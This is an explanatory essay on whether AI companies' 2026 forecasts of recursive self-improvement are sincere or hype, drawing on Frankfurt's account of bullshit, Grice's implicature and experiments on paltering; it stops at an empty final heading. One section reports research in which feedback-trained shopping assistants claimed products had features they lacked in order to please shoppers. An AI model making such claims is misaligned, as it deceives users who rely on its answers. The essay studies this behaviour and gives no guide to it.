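# Strategic amplification of honestly held AI forecasts

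## Why "sincere or hype" runs two questions together

Strategic amplification is the practice of choosing, wording, timing or repeating an honestly held claim for its effect, so that the audience takes away more than the speaker believes. Whether AI companies do this became a subject of debate in June 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI both published documents about AI taking over the work of building AI. A company can believe everything it says and also be trying to sell something, so what it believes and why it is speaking are separate questions. Readers treated them as one when they argued over whether the companies were sincere or selling something.

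### What "recursive self-improvement" means

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a still better one. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later popularized the name "recursive self-improvement". Good's argument starts from a machine that already surpasses people at every intellectual activity, so it does not cover the systems AI companies have today, which do only part of the design work.

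In the strict sense, recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and building their own more capable successors with little or no human work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 4, 2026) uses the term this way, for a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". The Economist (2026) pointed out in *What does "recursive self-improvement" mean for the technology?* that this would require AI to take over all the jobs of the people who devise algorithms, write code, find training data and check models for safety.

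OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement much more loosely, as AI development that "is itself accelerated by AI". A programmer who asks a chatbot for help with a training script already meets that definition. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. The reporters, whose article Fortune ran as *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), found that companies' definitions range from any AI feedback at all to full autonomy. The same term therefore covers both a loose claim that is nearly undeniable and a strict claim that is momentous.

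More of the loose kind does not automatically add up to the strict kind, because when one part of a process speeds up, the slow parts still limit the overall speed. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic ran into it when Claude, its AI model, was producing most of the company's code and human review became the bottleneck.

### The claims of June 2026 and the reactions

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote Anthropic's report, said that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged. They argued that the trend points toward a system that builds its own successor, and warned that this "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". They did not claim that Anthropic had reached recursive self-improvement, and they said it was not inevitable. They thought the most likely future was one in which AI does most of the work and people still choose the direction.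 They also wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, under an agreement among leading developers in several countries, each able to verify that the others had stopped.

Two days earlier, OpenAI had written that it saw "early signs of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in today's systems" and had asked the US government to develop ways to measure progress toward RSI. According to Fortune (2026), by September the company had announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and that it was making strong progress toward an automated researcher by March 2028.

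The June documents drew immediate criticism. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, wrote in a post that the big AI companies were "all jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train". Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* cited the post. In *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, called the report "to some degree" a bait and switch because Anthropic had raised the prospect of humans losing control of AI but had shown faster coding under human control. He granted that the advances in coding were considerable. Outlook Business reported that he also criticized the proposed pause as "an option they don't actually plan to take".

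Others doubted the forecast without making accusations. DeepLearning.AI, an AI education company, collected several of these reactions in *RSI Is the New AGI*. Arun Rao, an adjunct professor at UCLA, expected "a longer journey than Anthropic expects". The policy researcher Miles Brundage said he was not "that RSI pilled" compared with some of his peers. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, saw a bit of navel-gazing, "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's report. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz made the opposite complaint in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, where he said he thought OpenAI was not being frank about the full scope of the problem.

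### The case that they believe it, and the case that they are selling

Anthropic's forecasters appear to believe what they say. Favaro and Clark volunteered that their headline figure for output per engineer almost certainly overstates the real gain, and that one of their comparisons between Claude and human researchers was not like for like. Clark has also put a probability and a date on his own forecast, so the public will be able to see if he is wrong. Anthropic's leaders have worried about runaway AI for years. The Economist remarked that any market leader would like its competitors to stop trying to catch up, but still judged that Anthropic's leaders "seem sincere". Companies like Anthropic probably also attract many believers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggested to Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, that people who are very optimistic about present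 techniques are more likely to work at the companies pursuing them.

Warnings are also an odd way to sell a product, because a company that only wanted sales would have safer things to publish. Even the computer scientist Cal Newport, one of Anthropic's harshest critics, thinks its habit of stressing its own products' dangers could hurt it in court, although in *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop* he takes the oddness as a sign of bad faith.

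The case that the report was a sales pitch is at least as easy to make. Anthropic sells a coding tool, and the report's main evidence is the amount of code the tool writes. The report came out days after the company had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and Nolan (2026) said in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that the timing was "raising some eyebrows". Luke James noted in *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message*, published by Tom's Hardware, that nobody outside the company had audited the internal figures.

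The offer to pause commits Anthropic to nothing unless its rivals stop too. Nolan added that in February Anthropic had dropped a commitment to train a system only if it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2026), proposed as a test of good faith that a lab that wants a slowdown and has the top-ranked model should bar itself from using that model for frontier research. Anthropic's position is that a pause by one lab would change who is in front and accomplish much less than a coordinated one. That position is coherent, but a company with no wish to stop could be expected to take it too.

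These two cases are almost independent. The share offering is no reason to doubt that Clark believes his dated forecast, and his believing it doesn't make the report any less useful to Anthropic for raising money. Yet Newport writes that there are "really only two options" for the companies' intentions. In the first, they believe their systems have a real chance of doing enormous damage, and the only moral course is to stop building them. In the second, they are not really concerned, and they frighten people to inflate the perceived power of the technology before a share sale, to attract engineers, or to burden smaller rivals with regulation.

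Newport attributes all of those ulterior reasons to people who don't believe the forecast, but a believer could have any of them too. An executive who is convinced that recursive self-improvement is close gains just as much when investors become convinced of it. A person either believes the forecast or doesn't, but Newport draws conclusions about motive from this division, and belief alone doesn't determine motive. Whether a believer ought to stop building is a serious but separate question, and answering it would not explain why the believer published a report.

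### Belief and purpose

A statement can be both sincere and hype, because sincerity depends on what the speaker believes, while hype depends on the audience and the evidence. Sincerity is saying only what one believes, whatever one's motive and whether or not one is right. A lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false, made so that others will believe it. Hype is communication that leaves its audience with a higher estimate than the evidence supports, even if the speaker believes every word.

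The useful questions to ask about a forecast are whether the speaker believes it and what the speaker hopes to achieve by saying it. Their answers combine into four cases, shown here with invented examples.

| | Said to inform | Said for effect |
|---|---|---|
| Believed | Candid forecast: a researcher who expects recursive self-improvement by 2030 tells a parliamentary committee so, doubts included, because its members asked. | Strategic amplification: an executive with the same expectation and the same doubts puts the date in a headline, buries the doubts, and publishes in the week investors are deciding. |
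| Not believed | Relayed forecast: a spokesperson who privately thinks the research team is wrong reads out its forecast in full, because reporters asked what the team expects. | Lie: an executive who expects nothing of the kind for decades tells investors it is two years away, to lift the share price. |

The spokesperson doesn't deceive anyone as long as she makes clear whose forecast it is. In the cell below strategic amplification, "not believed" also covers a speaker who has no view either way, and such a speaker is not lying.

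The table's two columns are not sharply divided, because almost everyone who speaks wants some effect, including a doctor who tells a patient to stop smoking. A statement belongs in the right column when the wish for an effect shaped its wording, timing or repetition more than the listener's need for an accurate picture did. Strategic amplification is only part of its cell, because it also requires leaving the audience with a stronger forecast than the speaker holds. Someone can time an announcement for maximum attention and still leave the audience with exactly the speaker's own estimate.

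Suppose a chief executive puts the chance of strict recursive self-improvement by 2030 at 30%, and writes an essay intended to influence readers that leaves them at 60%. She has amplified her forecast, but whether she has also produced hype depends on what the evidence supports. If it supports 10%, the essay is hype, and it would have been hype even if she had candidly conveyed her own 30%. If it supports 70%, the essay is not hype, because her readers' estimate is still a little too low.

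This is why "they really believe it" doesn't answer Riedl. A persuasive believer who is wrong generates as much hype as a cynic with the same audience. Answering Riedl requires evidence about AI, and some has since been published. In November 2026 the evaluation organization METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic commissioned the study and, as Salvaggio notes, redacted the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. Still, it is the right kind of evidence, and it would count just as much if everyone at Anthropic were a cynic. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa also argued from evidence about AI in June, when he told Scientific American that more AI-written code showed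 a helpful technology and not "a great leap".

"It helps them" fails as proof of insincerity for a different reason. A company has reason to make a profitable claim whether or not its leaders believe it, so the claim is roughly as likely to come from a believer as from a liar and is weak evidence for either conclusion. The benefit does remove one reason for trust, because an admission that hurts the speaker is some evidence of sincerity, and a profitable announcement is much weaker evidence. A critic of the AI boom told Salon (2026) that companies stop growing once they saturate their markets, which gives them the same reason to lie about what comes next as to utter "what they believe to be premature truths".

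Giansiracusa did not think the pause proposal was "a genuine call to slow down", and Marcus agreed. If they are right, Anthropic was insincere about what it intends to do. Its forecast of what AI systems will be able to do could still be sincere, because a company could expect recursive self-improvement within a few years without intending to pause for it.

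## Frankfurt's indifference to truth, and whether a believer can show it

Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* (1986) is the standard philosophical account of people who speak for effect without lying. Frankfurt used "bullshit" for what people say when they do not care whether it is true. The charge seems to suit a company that profits from its own predictions, because a critic can make it without showing that anyone said something false. But it seems not to fit an executive who believes her forecast. Whether it can fit her depends on what she would have to be indifferent to, and Zubia Landa noted in *On bullshit and lies* (2025) that philosophers have yet to agree on that.

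### What the bullshitter does not care about

One of Frankfurt's examples is a Fourth of July orator who goes on about "our great and blessed country" and the divine guidance its founders enjoyed. The orator wants his audience to think that he is a patriot with deep feelings. He isn't lying, because he doesn't much mind what they believe about American history, whereas a liar would be trying to give them beliefs about it that he thinks are false. Frankfurt calls this "humbug", a politer word than "bullshit" that he takes from the philosopher Max Black, but later writers treat the orator as the model bullshitter.

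Another example comes from Fania Pascal, who knew Ludwig Wittgenstein in Cambridge in the 1930s. She had just had her tonsils out when she told him that she felt like a dog that had been run over. Wittgenstein was disgusted and replied that she didn't know what such a dog feels like. Frankfurt finds this absurdly intolerant and wonders whether it was a joke that misfired, but he takes the complaint seriously. Pascal did feel bad, so she wasn't lying, and she hadn't made a careless mistake either. She had offered what sounded like a specific description of her feelings without trying to get it right. Frankfurt regards this "indifference to how things really are" as the essence of bullshit.

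A forecaster can show the same indifference to truth while believing the gist of her forecast. Suppose an executive has a general sense that AI will soon do most AI research, and tells an interviewer it will happen by spring 2029 because a season sounds more expert than "soon". She believes the general idea but made up the date, much as Pascal made up how a run-over dog feels.

People can be indifferent to truth and still choose their words carefully. Frankfurt's classic cases come from advertising, public relations and politics, where skilled people use market research and opinion polls to make sure every word has exactly the effect they want.

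A liar, by contrast, has to attend to the truth, because he must think he knows what is true in order to say something else, and he must fit his falsehood among the surrounding facts. The bullshitter picks or makes up statements to suit his purpose. For most people, Frankfurt writes, a statement's falsity is a reason not to make it, even if other reasons often outweigh it. For the bullshitter, it is no reason for or against making the statement. Frankfurt concludes that bullshit is a greater enemy of the truth than lying, because people who keep making assertions without attending to the facts may lose the habit of attending to them.

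That prediction looks too strong. Reitsma (2025), in *Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation*, imagines an advertiser who never asks whether a diet pill works but studies closely what customers will believe. The advertiser is indifferent only to the truth about the pill. A company could likewise be careless about its forecasts but meticulous about its engineering.

The bullshitter ignores the truth but doesn't try to avoid it, so what he says may well be true. Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which can be an exact copy of the real thing and still be objectionable because of how it was made. The bullshitter has to hide only what he is doing, which he does by passing for someone trying to report the facts. A forecast can therefore come true and still have been bullshit when it was made.

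Maes and Schaubroeck, in *Different Kinds and Aspects of Bullshit*, object that Pascal wasn't hiding anything, and conclude that indifference is enough for bullshit, even without pretence. The objection is a good one, but it matters little for companies, because a company that openly admitted its forecast was careless would not persuade many investors.

Frankfurt's essay ends with an attack on sincerity. He writes that some people lose confidence that anyone can know how things are, so they stop trying to describe the world correctly and try instead to describe themselves honestly. He thinks this is a mistake, because we have no special reason to expect facts about ourselves to be easier to know than other facts. He argues that our natures are elusive, and that "sincerity itself is bullshit" to the extent that they are.

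Frankfurt's line that "sincerity itself is bullshit" goes further than his argument supports. A forecaster who reports that she puts the chance of something at 30% may be somewhat wrong about what she believes, but she still gives her listeners information. Frankfurt is right, though, that people can substitute honesty about themselves for accuracy about the world, and this is unusually tempting in forecasting. Nobody can check a claim about 2030 yet, so people argue about the forecaster's belief, which is the closest fact available.

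### Whether belief rules out indifference

Frankfurt writes that producing bullshit does not require any conviction about what is true, which leaves room for a bullshitter who has one. He also calls indifference to truth the essence of bullshit. Reitsma finds the two remarks inconsistent, but they are compatible if a person can believe something and not care whether it is true. Reitsma describes such a person, an orator who idly believes that God founded the United States to be an example to the world but cares about neither God nor America. The orator says it to look like a deep-thinking patriot.

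Frankfurt later accepted half of this, that someone can lie and bullshit at the same time. In a 2002 reply to a critic, which Stokke and Fallis quote in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars* (2025), he wrote that advertisers generally decide what to say without caring what the truth is, and that if they happen to know their claims are false, they are lying as well as bullshitting. If someone who disbelieves a statement can be indifferent to its truth, someone who believes it probably can be too.

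Stokke and Fallis explore a test for indifference to truth. Under this test, a speaker is not guided by the truth of a statement if she would make it for the same reasons whether she believed or disbelieved it. In their example, an orator tells the story of George Washington and the cherry tree, which she believes. If she would have told it to look patriotic even if she had thought it was false, it is an accident that she said something she believed. A speaker can still aim to persuade, comfort or advise and pass the test, as long as her reasons would change with her beliefs.

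Jerry lies to get out of a dinner invitation, claiming that he is seeing his mother that night. If he really had been seeing her, he would have said so because it was true, so on this view he is merely lying. Louise tells a customer that it always rains in Chicago at this time of year because she wants to sell him an umbrella. She would have said it for the same reason even if she had believed it, so she is bullshitting. Stokke and Fallis admit that someone could ask why Louise, if she believed it, wouldn't also say it because it was true. Their answer depends on stipulating what is in her mind. That is easy in a story, but with a real executive it requires working out what the executive would have said if they had believed something else.

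The philosopher Kenny Easwaran defines bullshitting differently. According to Stokke and Fallis, he counts people as bullshitting if their main goal doesn't require the audience to believe them by trusting their honesty, or if it does require that and they have no belief about whether what they say is true. By this definition, an executive who believes her forecast and needs investors to believe it so she can raise money is not bullshitting, but one who makes the same forecast only to seem visionary is. Anyone worried about misled investors would want the opposite result.

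### Two speakers and four claims

Two hypothetical AI executives have identical beliefs. Speaker A makes a claim only if she believes it and it is useful to her company. Speaker B makes any claim that is useful. Each has four claims to choose from.

| Possible claim | Believed? | Useful? | Does A say it? | Does B say it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI will do most of our research within three years." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
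| "Checking the AI's work will slow us down for years." | Yes | No | No | No |
| "AI will design its own successor next year without human help." | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| "AI progress has stopped." | No | No | No | No |

Both executives say that AI will do most of their research within three years, and both believe it. If they changed their minds, A would stop saying it, but B would carry on. B is therefore a bullshitter in Frankfurt's sense, even while she believes what she says. Neither the forecast itself nor proof that the speaker believes it can distinguish her from A.

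To identify B, a listener must hear her claim that AI will design its own successor next year and know that she doesn't believe it. A avoids saying things she doesn't believe, but believing something is never enough reason for her to say it. Her habit shows in what she leaves out. She doesn't mention how long checking will slow the company down, though a candid speaker would.

A might defend herself with an example from Cova's *What's Wrong with Bullshit* (2024). A scientist wants a Nobel Prize more than he wants the truth, but he knows that only a true theory will win it, so he scrutinizes his evidence and corrects his mistakes. Cova thinks it would be strange to call him a bullshitter, and that seems right, because an ulterior motive doesn't make a speaker indifferent to the truth. But the scientist gets his prize only if his whole theory holds up, including the parts he would rather not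 examine, whereas A gets her reward as long as each sentence passes a check, even if the sentences together give a false impression.

Hedging weakens her rule further. A can't say that AI will design its own successor next year, but she can say that it could if she thinks there is a small chance of it. Almost any useful claim becomes believable if the hedge is weak enough, so a rule of saying only what one believes excludes very little. Putting a number on the claim makes the rule strict again. If A thinks the chance is 5%, she can still say "could", but she can't say "40%".

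*Fighting falsity* (Aird 2025) calls the general practice "hedged bullshitting". One of its examples is a social media post that said a Donald Trump rally "might break 100,000 attendees", above a picture of about 10,000 people; the final count was 21,000. A hedge reduces what the speaker has to answer for. It is fair to ask someone who says "Kenji ate the ragù" how they know, but the question is out of place if they say "Kenji ate the ragù, I think", because they never claimed to know.

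Aird also argues that hedged bullshit refutes Frankfurt, because a hedge openly raises the possibility of error while Frankfurt's bullshit has no connection to truth. This seems to confuse the speaker's words with the speaker's motive. A hedge makes the speaker look concerned about accuracy, and Frankfurt's bullshitter pretends to be more concerned about it than he is.

### True sentences and the question people asked

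Philosophers had already noticed speakers like A. Cova quotes an example from Thomas Carson in which a television interviewer asks a politician who opposes abortion whether she would nominate Supreme Court justices who support *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that recognized a constitutional right to abortion. She doesn't want to lose voters who favor that right, so she says that many factors matter, that the court is a venerable institution, and that she would choose someone with an outstanding legal mind. She takes great care to say nothing false. Carson thinks she is bullshitting anyway, and concludes that Frankfurt was wrong about the essence of bullshit.

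If Carson is right, a forecaster can't clear herself by showing that she believed every sentence. If an executive is asked how soon AI will design its own successors and answers with an accurate figure for how much code AI writes, she is in much the same position as the politician.

In an earlier paper, from 2017, Stokke and Fallis tried to save Frankfurt's idea by changing what the bullshitter is indifferent to. They proposed that she is indifferent to inquiry, the shared project of finding out how things are, which a conversation breaks up into particular questions. In the definition that Cova quotes, a person bullshits relative to a question if she offers an answer without being concerned that her evidence suggests it is true, or that her evidence suggests it is false. This covers Carson's politician, who cares whether her sentences are true but doesn't care about answering the question.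 Under this definition, an accusation of bullshitting also has to specify a question. The executive may care about getting the share of AI-written code right but not care at all about when AI will design its successors, which is what her listener wanted to know.

Cova objects that defining bullshit as indifference to truth includes too many people. A philosophy student who gives the interpretation her teacher wants in an exam, without caring whether it is correct, would count as bullshitting, and so would anyone who answers "fine" out of habit when asked how they are. The exam, at least, is a poor guide to forecasting, because people who read a company's forecast often rely on the company for information about AI, while the examiner doesn't rely on the student for information about the philosopher.

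The same approach shows what A can be indifferent to. The chief executive who gave recursive self-improvement by 2030 a 30% chance, and left her readers at 60%, may have believed every sentence of her essay. But if she would have written the same essay from the same true and useful facts had her own estimate been 10%, then her view of the main question had no influence on what she told people about it. This applies Stokke and Fallis's newer test to a whole essay. A can fail the test on the essay even if she passes it on every sentence. So a believer can be indifferent to truth in something very close to Frankfurt's sense, because she can be careful about each statement without caring what overall impression they give.

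Cova considers and rejects a similar repair to Frankfurt's account, which would locate the bullshit in indifference to what the words imply. The example is a restaurant menu that describes fish and potatoes as a "tasty fisherman's hodgepodge on a bed of finely crushed puree". The writer has made sure that the words match the dish, but Cova doubts that a fancy menu implies anything more precise than a general impression. This doubt has less force for forecasts, because the impression a reader takes away is roughly the probability she would give if asked for one.

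Cova also points out that the menu would still be bullshit if its writer were deliberately trying to mislead diners, which is a problem for the repair. An executive who never wonders what readers will conclude is indifferent, but one who expects and wants them to end up at 60% is not. The second executive has her own estimate and is leading people away from it. This is closer to what Frankfurt thinks liars do, although she does it by paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

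In Reitsma's story about a diet pill, two executives, Edwina and her colleague Winnie, help make an advertisement which suggests that scientists have approved the pill. Edwina has never asked herself whether the pill works, while Winnie knows that nobody has shown it does. Reitsma would call both of them bullshitters, because Reitsma defines bullshitting as deceptive insinuation, but only Edwina is indifferent to the truth in Frankfurt's sense. Strategic amplification includes people like both of them, so Frankfurt's term describes only part of it.

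### Judging the text instead of the speaker

G. A. Cohen, whose criticism Frankfurt answered in 2002, thought that some bullshit has nothing to do with the speaker's state of mind. His example was the French Marxists around Louis Althusser. He considered at least some of them honest thinkers, but he thought their texts were bullshit because nobody could make them clear without turning them into different texts. Maes and Schaubroeck describe his test for this kind of unclarity, which is to add or remove a "not" and see whether the passage becomes any more or less plausible.

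A forecast with a date and a defined event easily passes Cohen's test. "AI will design its own successor by 2030" clearly means something different from its negation. By Cohen's standard, the forecast is not bullshit even when B makes it, whereas a hopelessly obscure forecast would be bullshit however sincere the person making it.

Cohen also complained about claims with two readings, one true but uninteresting and the other interesting but obviously false. "We see early signs of recursive self-improvement" is partly like this, although its strict reading is disputed, not obviously false. The speaker could show which reading she meant by defining the term in one sentence, so the claim isn't hopelessly unclear. But she can still misuse it by defending the modest reading while her audience remembers the dramatic one.

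Cova's broader standard fits this problem better. A claim is bullshit if it seems to contribute something interesting to an inquiry, but a minimally competent person who looked into it would find the contribution much less interesting. The menu meets this standard because "hodgepodge" turns out to mean fish and potatoes. A loose claim about recursive self-improvement, presented to sound like the strict one, would be bullshit for the same reason, whatever the speaker believes.

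This is a practical advantage for outsiders, who have only the text to judge by. But it can't be used to assess B when her forecast happens to be clear, interesting and well supported. Cova concedes the general point, using the example of a public figure who condemns wrongdoing only to improve their image but whose moral claims are correct. Cova says the figure is bullshitting even though the claims aren't bullshit.

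### Trying to measure indifference

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to put a number on Frankfurt's idea for AI language models. Their "bullshit index" compares what a model treats as true with what it claims. For each of many statements they record a belief *p*, the probability the model gives to the statement being true, and a claim *y*, which is 1 if the model says the statement is true and 0 if it says the statement is false. The index is

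BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(q(1 − q)).

Here μ₁ is the average belief in the statements the model claims are true, μ₀ is the average belief in those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claims are true. r is a point-biserial correlation, which is the ordinary correlation when one of the two variables can only be 0 or 1.

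The index is near 0 when claims follow beliefs closely (r near 1) and near 1 when claims are unrelated to beliefs (r near 0). A consistent liar, who always claims the opposite of what she believes, has an r near −1 and so also scores near 0. This is deliberate, because Frankfurt held that liars pay attention to the truth. The sign of r distinguishes the liar from the honest speaker.

We can try the formula on A and B by counting a claim as 1 if the executive makes it and 0 if she stays silent, and a belief as 1 if she holds it and 0 if she doesn't. This stretches the original definition, which doesn't cover silence. Across the four claims, B believes half of what she says and half of what she leaves unsaid, so her r is 0 and her index is 1. A believes everything she says and a third of what she leaves unsaid, so her r is about 0.58 and her index is about 0.42. A candid speaker, who makes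 only the two claims she believes, has an index of 0.

If we drop the two claims on which belief and usefulness disagree, we are left with the forecast that AI will do most of the research and the claim that progress has stopped. A, B and the candid speaker all make the forecast, which they believe, and none of them makes the other claim, so they all score a perfect 0. If only the forecast is left, nothing varies and the formula gives no answer. We therefore can't tell which kind of speaker a company is from a record of claims it both believes and benefits from, however long the record gets.

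The same thing happened in Liang and colleagues' experiment on AI shopping assistants. They compared small language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly, in this case for immediate customer satisfaction. They controlled the information the assistant had about whether the cheapest product had a feature the shopper wanted, and used a second language model to classify the assistant's statements about that feature.

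| What the assistant knew about the feature | Said the product had it, before training | Said the product had it, after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

These figures are for Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. Someone who tested it only on products that had the feature would have concluded that the training made it more truthful. The training made it less truthful when the pleasing answer was false or unsupported. On the original test data, the bullshit index rose by 0.285, more than a quarter of its scale. The models' beliefs did not become less accurate to the same extent, and Liang and colleagues conclude that the training mainly weakened the models' commitment to reporting the truth, rather than confusing them about it.

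The index is hard to use on people for two reasons. The researchers estimated belief from the probability a model gave to the first piece of its answer to a multiple-choice question, and nobody can measure that in an executive. The index also requires answers of "true" or "false". If an interviewer made A answer all four questions, and she still said only what she believed, she would score 0, the same as the candid speaker. The index would not measure her selective silence. Liang and colleagues do track paltering in their models, but they count it separately.

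The informative statements are those where what a speaker believes differs from what is advantageous to say. Anthropic's June report admitted that its headline productivity figure was too high. It seems A would have left that out, but she would have included it if she had thought of how an admission can make the rest of a document more persuasive.

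## How true statements can add up to a misleading forecast

An executive who says only what she believes can still mislead her listeners, because they have to guess at whatever she leaves out. She has many beliefs about AI. Some would help her company if people heard them, some would hurt it, and most are dull. She publishes a few, and her listeners usually assume those few are typical of the rest. If she picked them because they were impressive, her listeners will overestimate how impressive the rest are.

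### What listeners add for themselves

Listeners reasonably fill gaps in what they hear, and ordinary conversation depends on it. In *Logic and Conversation*, a lecture published in 1975, the philosopher Paul Grice used the word "implicature" for what a speaker conveys by saying something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives the example of Alan, who asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party and is told, "I have to work." Barb hasn't said that she isn't going, but Alan knows that this is what she means.

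Grice explained this by supposing that people expect each other to cooperate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, they expect a speaker to give as much information as the conversation requires and no more, try to say what is true, stay relevant and be clear. For forecasts, the important expectation is that the speaker will give enough information. Listeners normally infer from "Some athletes smoke" that not all athletes do, because someone who knew that they all did would have said so. But if the question was whether all athletes smoke, listeners infer from the same sentence that the speaker doesn't know.

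Listeners draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. *Grice on Implicature* reproduces Grice's example of a professor who recommends a student for a philosophy job by writing only that his English is excellent and that he attends tutorials regularly. Readers know what such a letter should cover, so they conclude that the student is bad at philosophy. But suppose someone asks a company how much AI has sped up its research, and the company replies with three measurements. Most listeners don't know what a full answer would cover, so they are likely to conclude that these are the measurements that matter, or that the company has no others.

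A speaker can usually cancel an implicature by adding a few words. Barb could have said that she had to work but might be able to leave early. A forecaster could say that AI may design its own successor as soon as 2027, although 2032 is more likely. If she believes both halves, she can always add the second without contradicting herself. She may leave it out through carelessness or for lack of space, but if she does so because it would weaken the impression she wants to give, she is using the implicature to mislead.

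Listeners also infer things that the speaker never meant to convey. To infer something is to acquire a belief, which can happen without the speaker implicating, or expressing, that belief. A reader who sees three steep graphs and decides that all of the company's research is speeding up may have reached that conclusion on their own, so the company can easily deny having suggested it.

### Lying and misleading

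The philosopher Jennifer Saul argues in *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said* (2012) that whether a person lies depends on what she says, not on what she conveys. Saul defines lying as saying something one believes to be false in a setting where one is vouching for its truth, excluding slips of the tongue and figures of speech such as irony. Her main example is Bill Clinton's statement in January 1998 that "there is no improper relationship" with Monica Lewinsky. The present tense made the sentence true because the relationship had ended months earlier, but many viewers concluded that there had never been one.

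Saul's definition of lying is lenient toward vague claims. "Charla's had enough" isn't true or false until the context supplies what she has had enough of, and sometimes the context allows several answers. In those cases, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains, Saul counts the speaker as lying only if the speaker believes that every acceptable completion is false. "AI has made our research three times faster" arguably needs completing too, because it doesn't specify which research, or faster than when. If the executive believes it about one kind of experiment since last year, and that is an acceptable completion, she hasn't lied, even if her listeners thought she meant the whole laboratory.

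Saul doesn't think misleading is generally morally better than lying. According to Webber (2023), her grounds are that the two need not differ in intention or outcome, or differ much in the means used. The best-known reply, from Jonathan Adler's reading of Kant, is that a liar is fully responsible for the listener's false belief, while someone who misleads is only partly responsible because the listener drew the inference. Saul answers that a mugger is no less guilty when the victim was walking through a dangerous area with a bulging wallet. Her reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds the comparison unsettling, since the victim doesn't have to do anything to be mugged, whereas the misled listener has to form the belief herself. That seems fair for listeners who could have checked, but it is weaker for forecasts based on a company's internal figures, which listeners can't check.

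### How speakers and listeners judge it

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) reports a series of experiments on paltering. The definition given to participants uses a forecast as its example. A company's sales have grown for ten years, but its negotiator expects them to be flat next year. When asked what she expects, she replies with a true statement about past sales, that they have grown consistently for ten years.

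In one experiment, 550 people recruited online imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start in the past year. A buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. Half of the participants could admit the problems or lie that there had been none. The others could admit the problems or palter, by saying that the car drove smoothly and had started without trouble in freezing weather. A sale earned a $1 bonus, and the chance of a sale was 30% for honesty, 60% for paltering and 80% for lying. Although paltering was less likely than lying to earn the bonus, 71% of those who could palter did so, compared with 55% of those who could lie. Participants also rated paltering as much more ethical than lying, at 4.05 against 2.12 on a seven-point scale.

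Another experiment tested how paltering affects the listener. Eighty students played landowners selling a property to buyers who were secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth far more for commercial development than for housing, and the sellers asked whether the buyer planned to develop it commercially. All the buyers planned to, but only some admitted it. Others lied that they planned to build housing, and others paltered by saying, "We have only ever developed residential property before."

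| | Buyer told the truth | Buyer paltered | Buyer lied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers who expected commercial use | 92% | 8% | 3% |
| Lowest price sellers would accept, on average | $53.6 million | $46.5 million | $45.2 million |
| Buyer's honesty, once sellers learned the truth (7 = very honest) | 5.99 | 2.98 | 2.32 |

The true sentence misled sellers almost as much as the lie did. The differences between paltering and lying in the table are not statistically significant, though with 80 participants a modest real difference could easily go undetected. An online version with 155 participants gave the same result, and those participants considered the palterer just as unethical as the liar.

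People who palter rate their own honesty higher than the people they mislead do. Rogers and colleagues had 98 pairs negotiate live over a chat program and told some of the buyers to palter. Those buyers rated their own honesty an average of 5.0 out of 7, while the sellers, once they knew the facts, rated it 2.8. When they reached a deal, buyers told to palter earned about $1.6 million more than buyers told to be honest, but 15% of their negotiations ended without a deal, compared with 2% for the other group. Counting the failed negotiations, the two groups earned practically the same, though a fifth of the buyers told to be honest paltered anyway.

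People who imagined using true statements to mislead a buyer about a car's engine also judged themselves more harshly if the buyer had asked about it directly (2.74 out of 7, where lower is harsher) than if they had volunteered the remark (3.41). By that standard, an executive who answers "When will this happen?" with a true but irrelevant trend behaves worse than one who puts the same trend in a blog post.

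The paper also contains a survey of 184 executives on a negotiation course, in which 52% said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations and 21% said they lied outright. The survey warrants caution because one of the paper's authors is Francesca Gino, whose tenure Harvard revoked in 2025 after concluding that she had manipulated data in other studies, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page about who collected the paper's data, three of her four co-authors say she was involved in collecting data for this survey but not for any of the experiments. The fourth didn't know. One of the co-authors, Todd Rogers, has posted the survey data online.

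The experiments probably overstate what a company risks by misleading people with true statements about the future. The researchers told every seller the truth within minutes. Nobody can do that for a forecast about 2032, and by then few people will remember how the company worded it.

### A date from the early end

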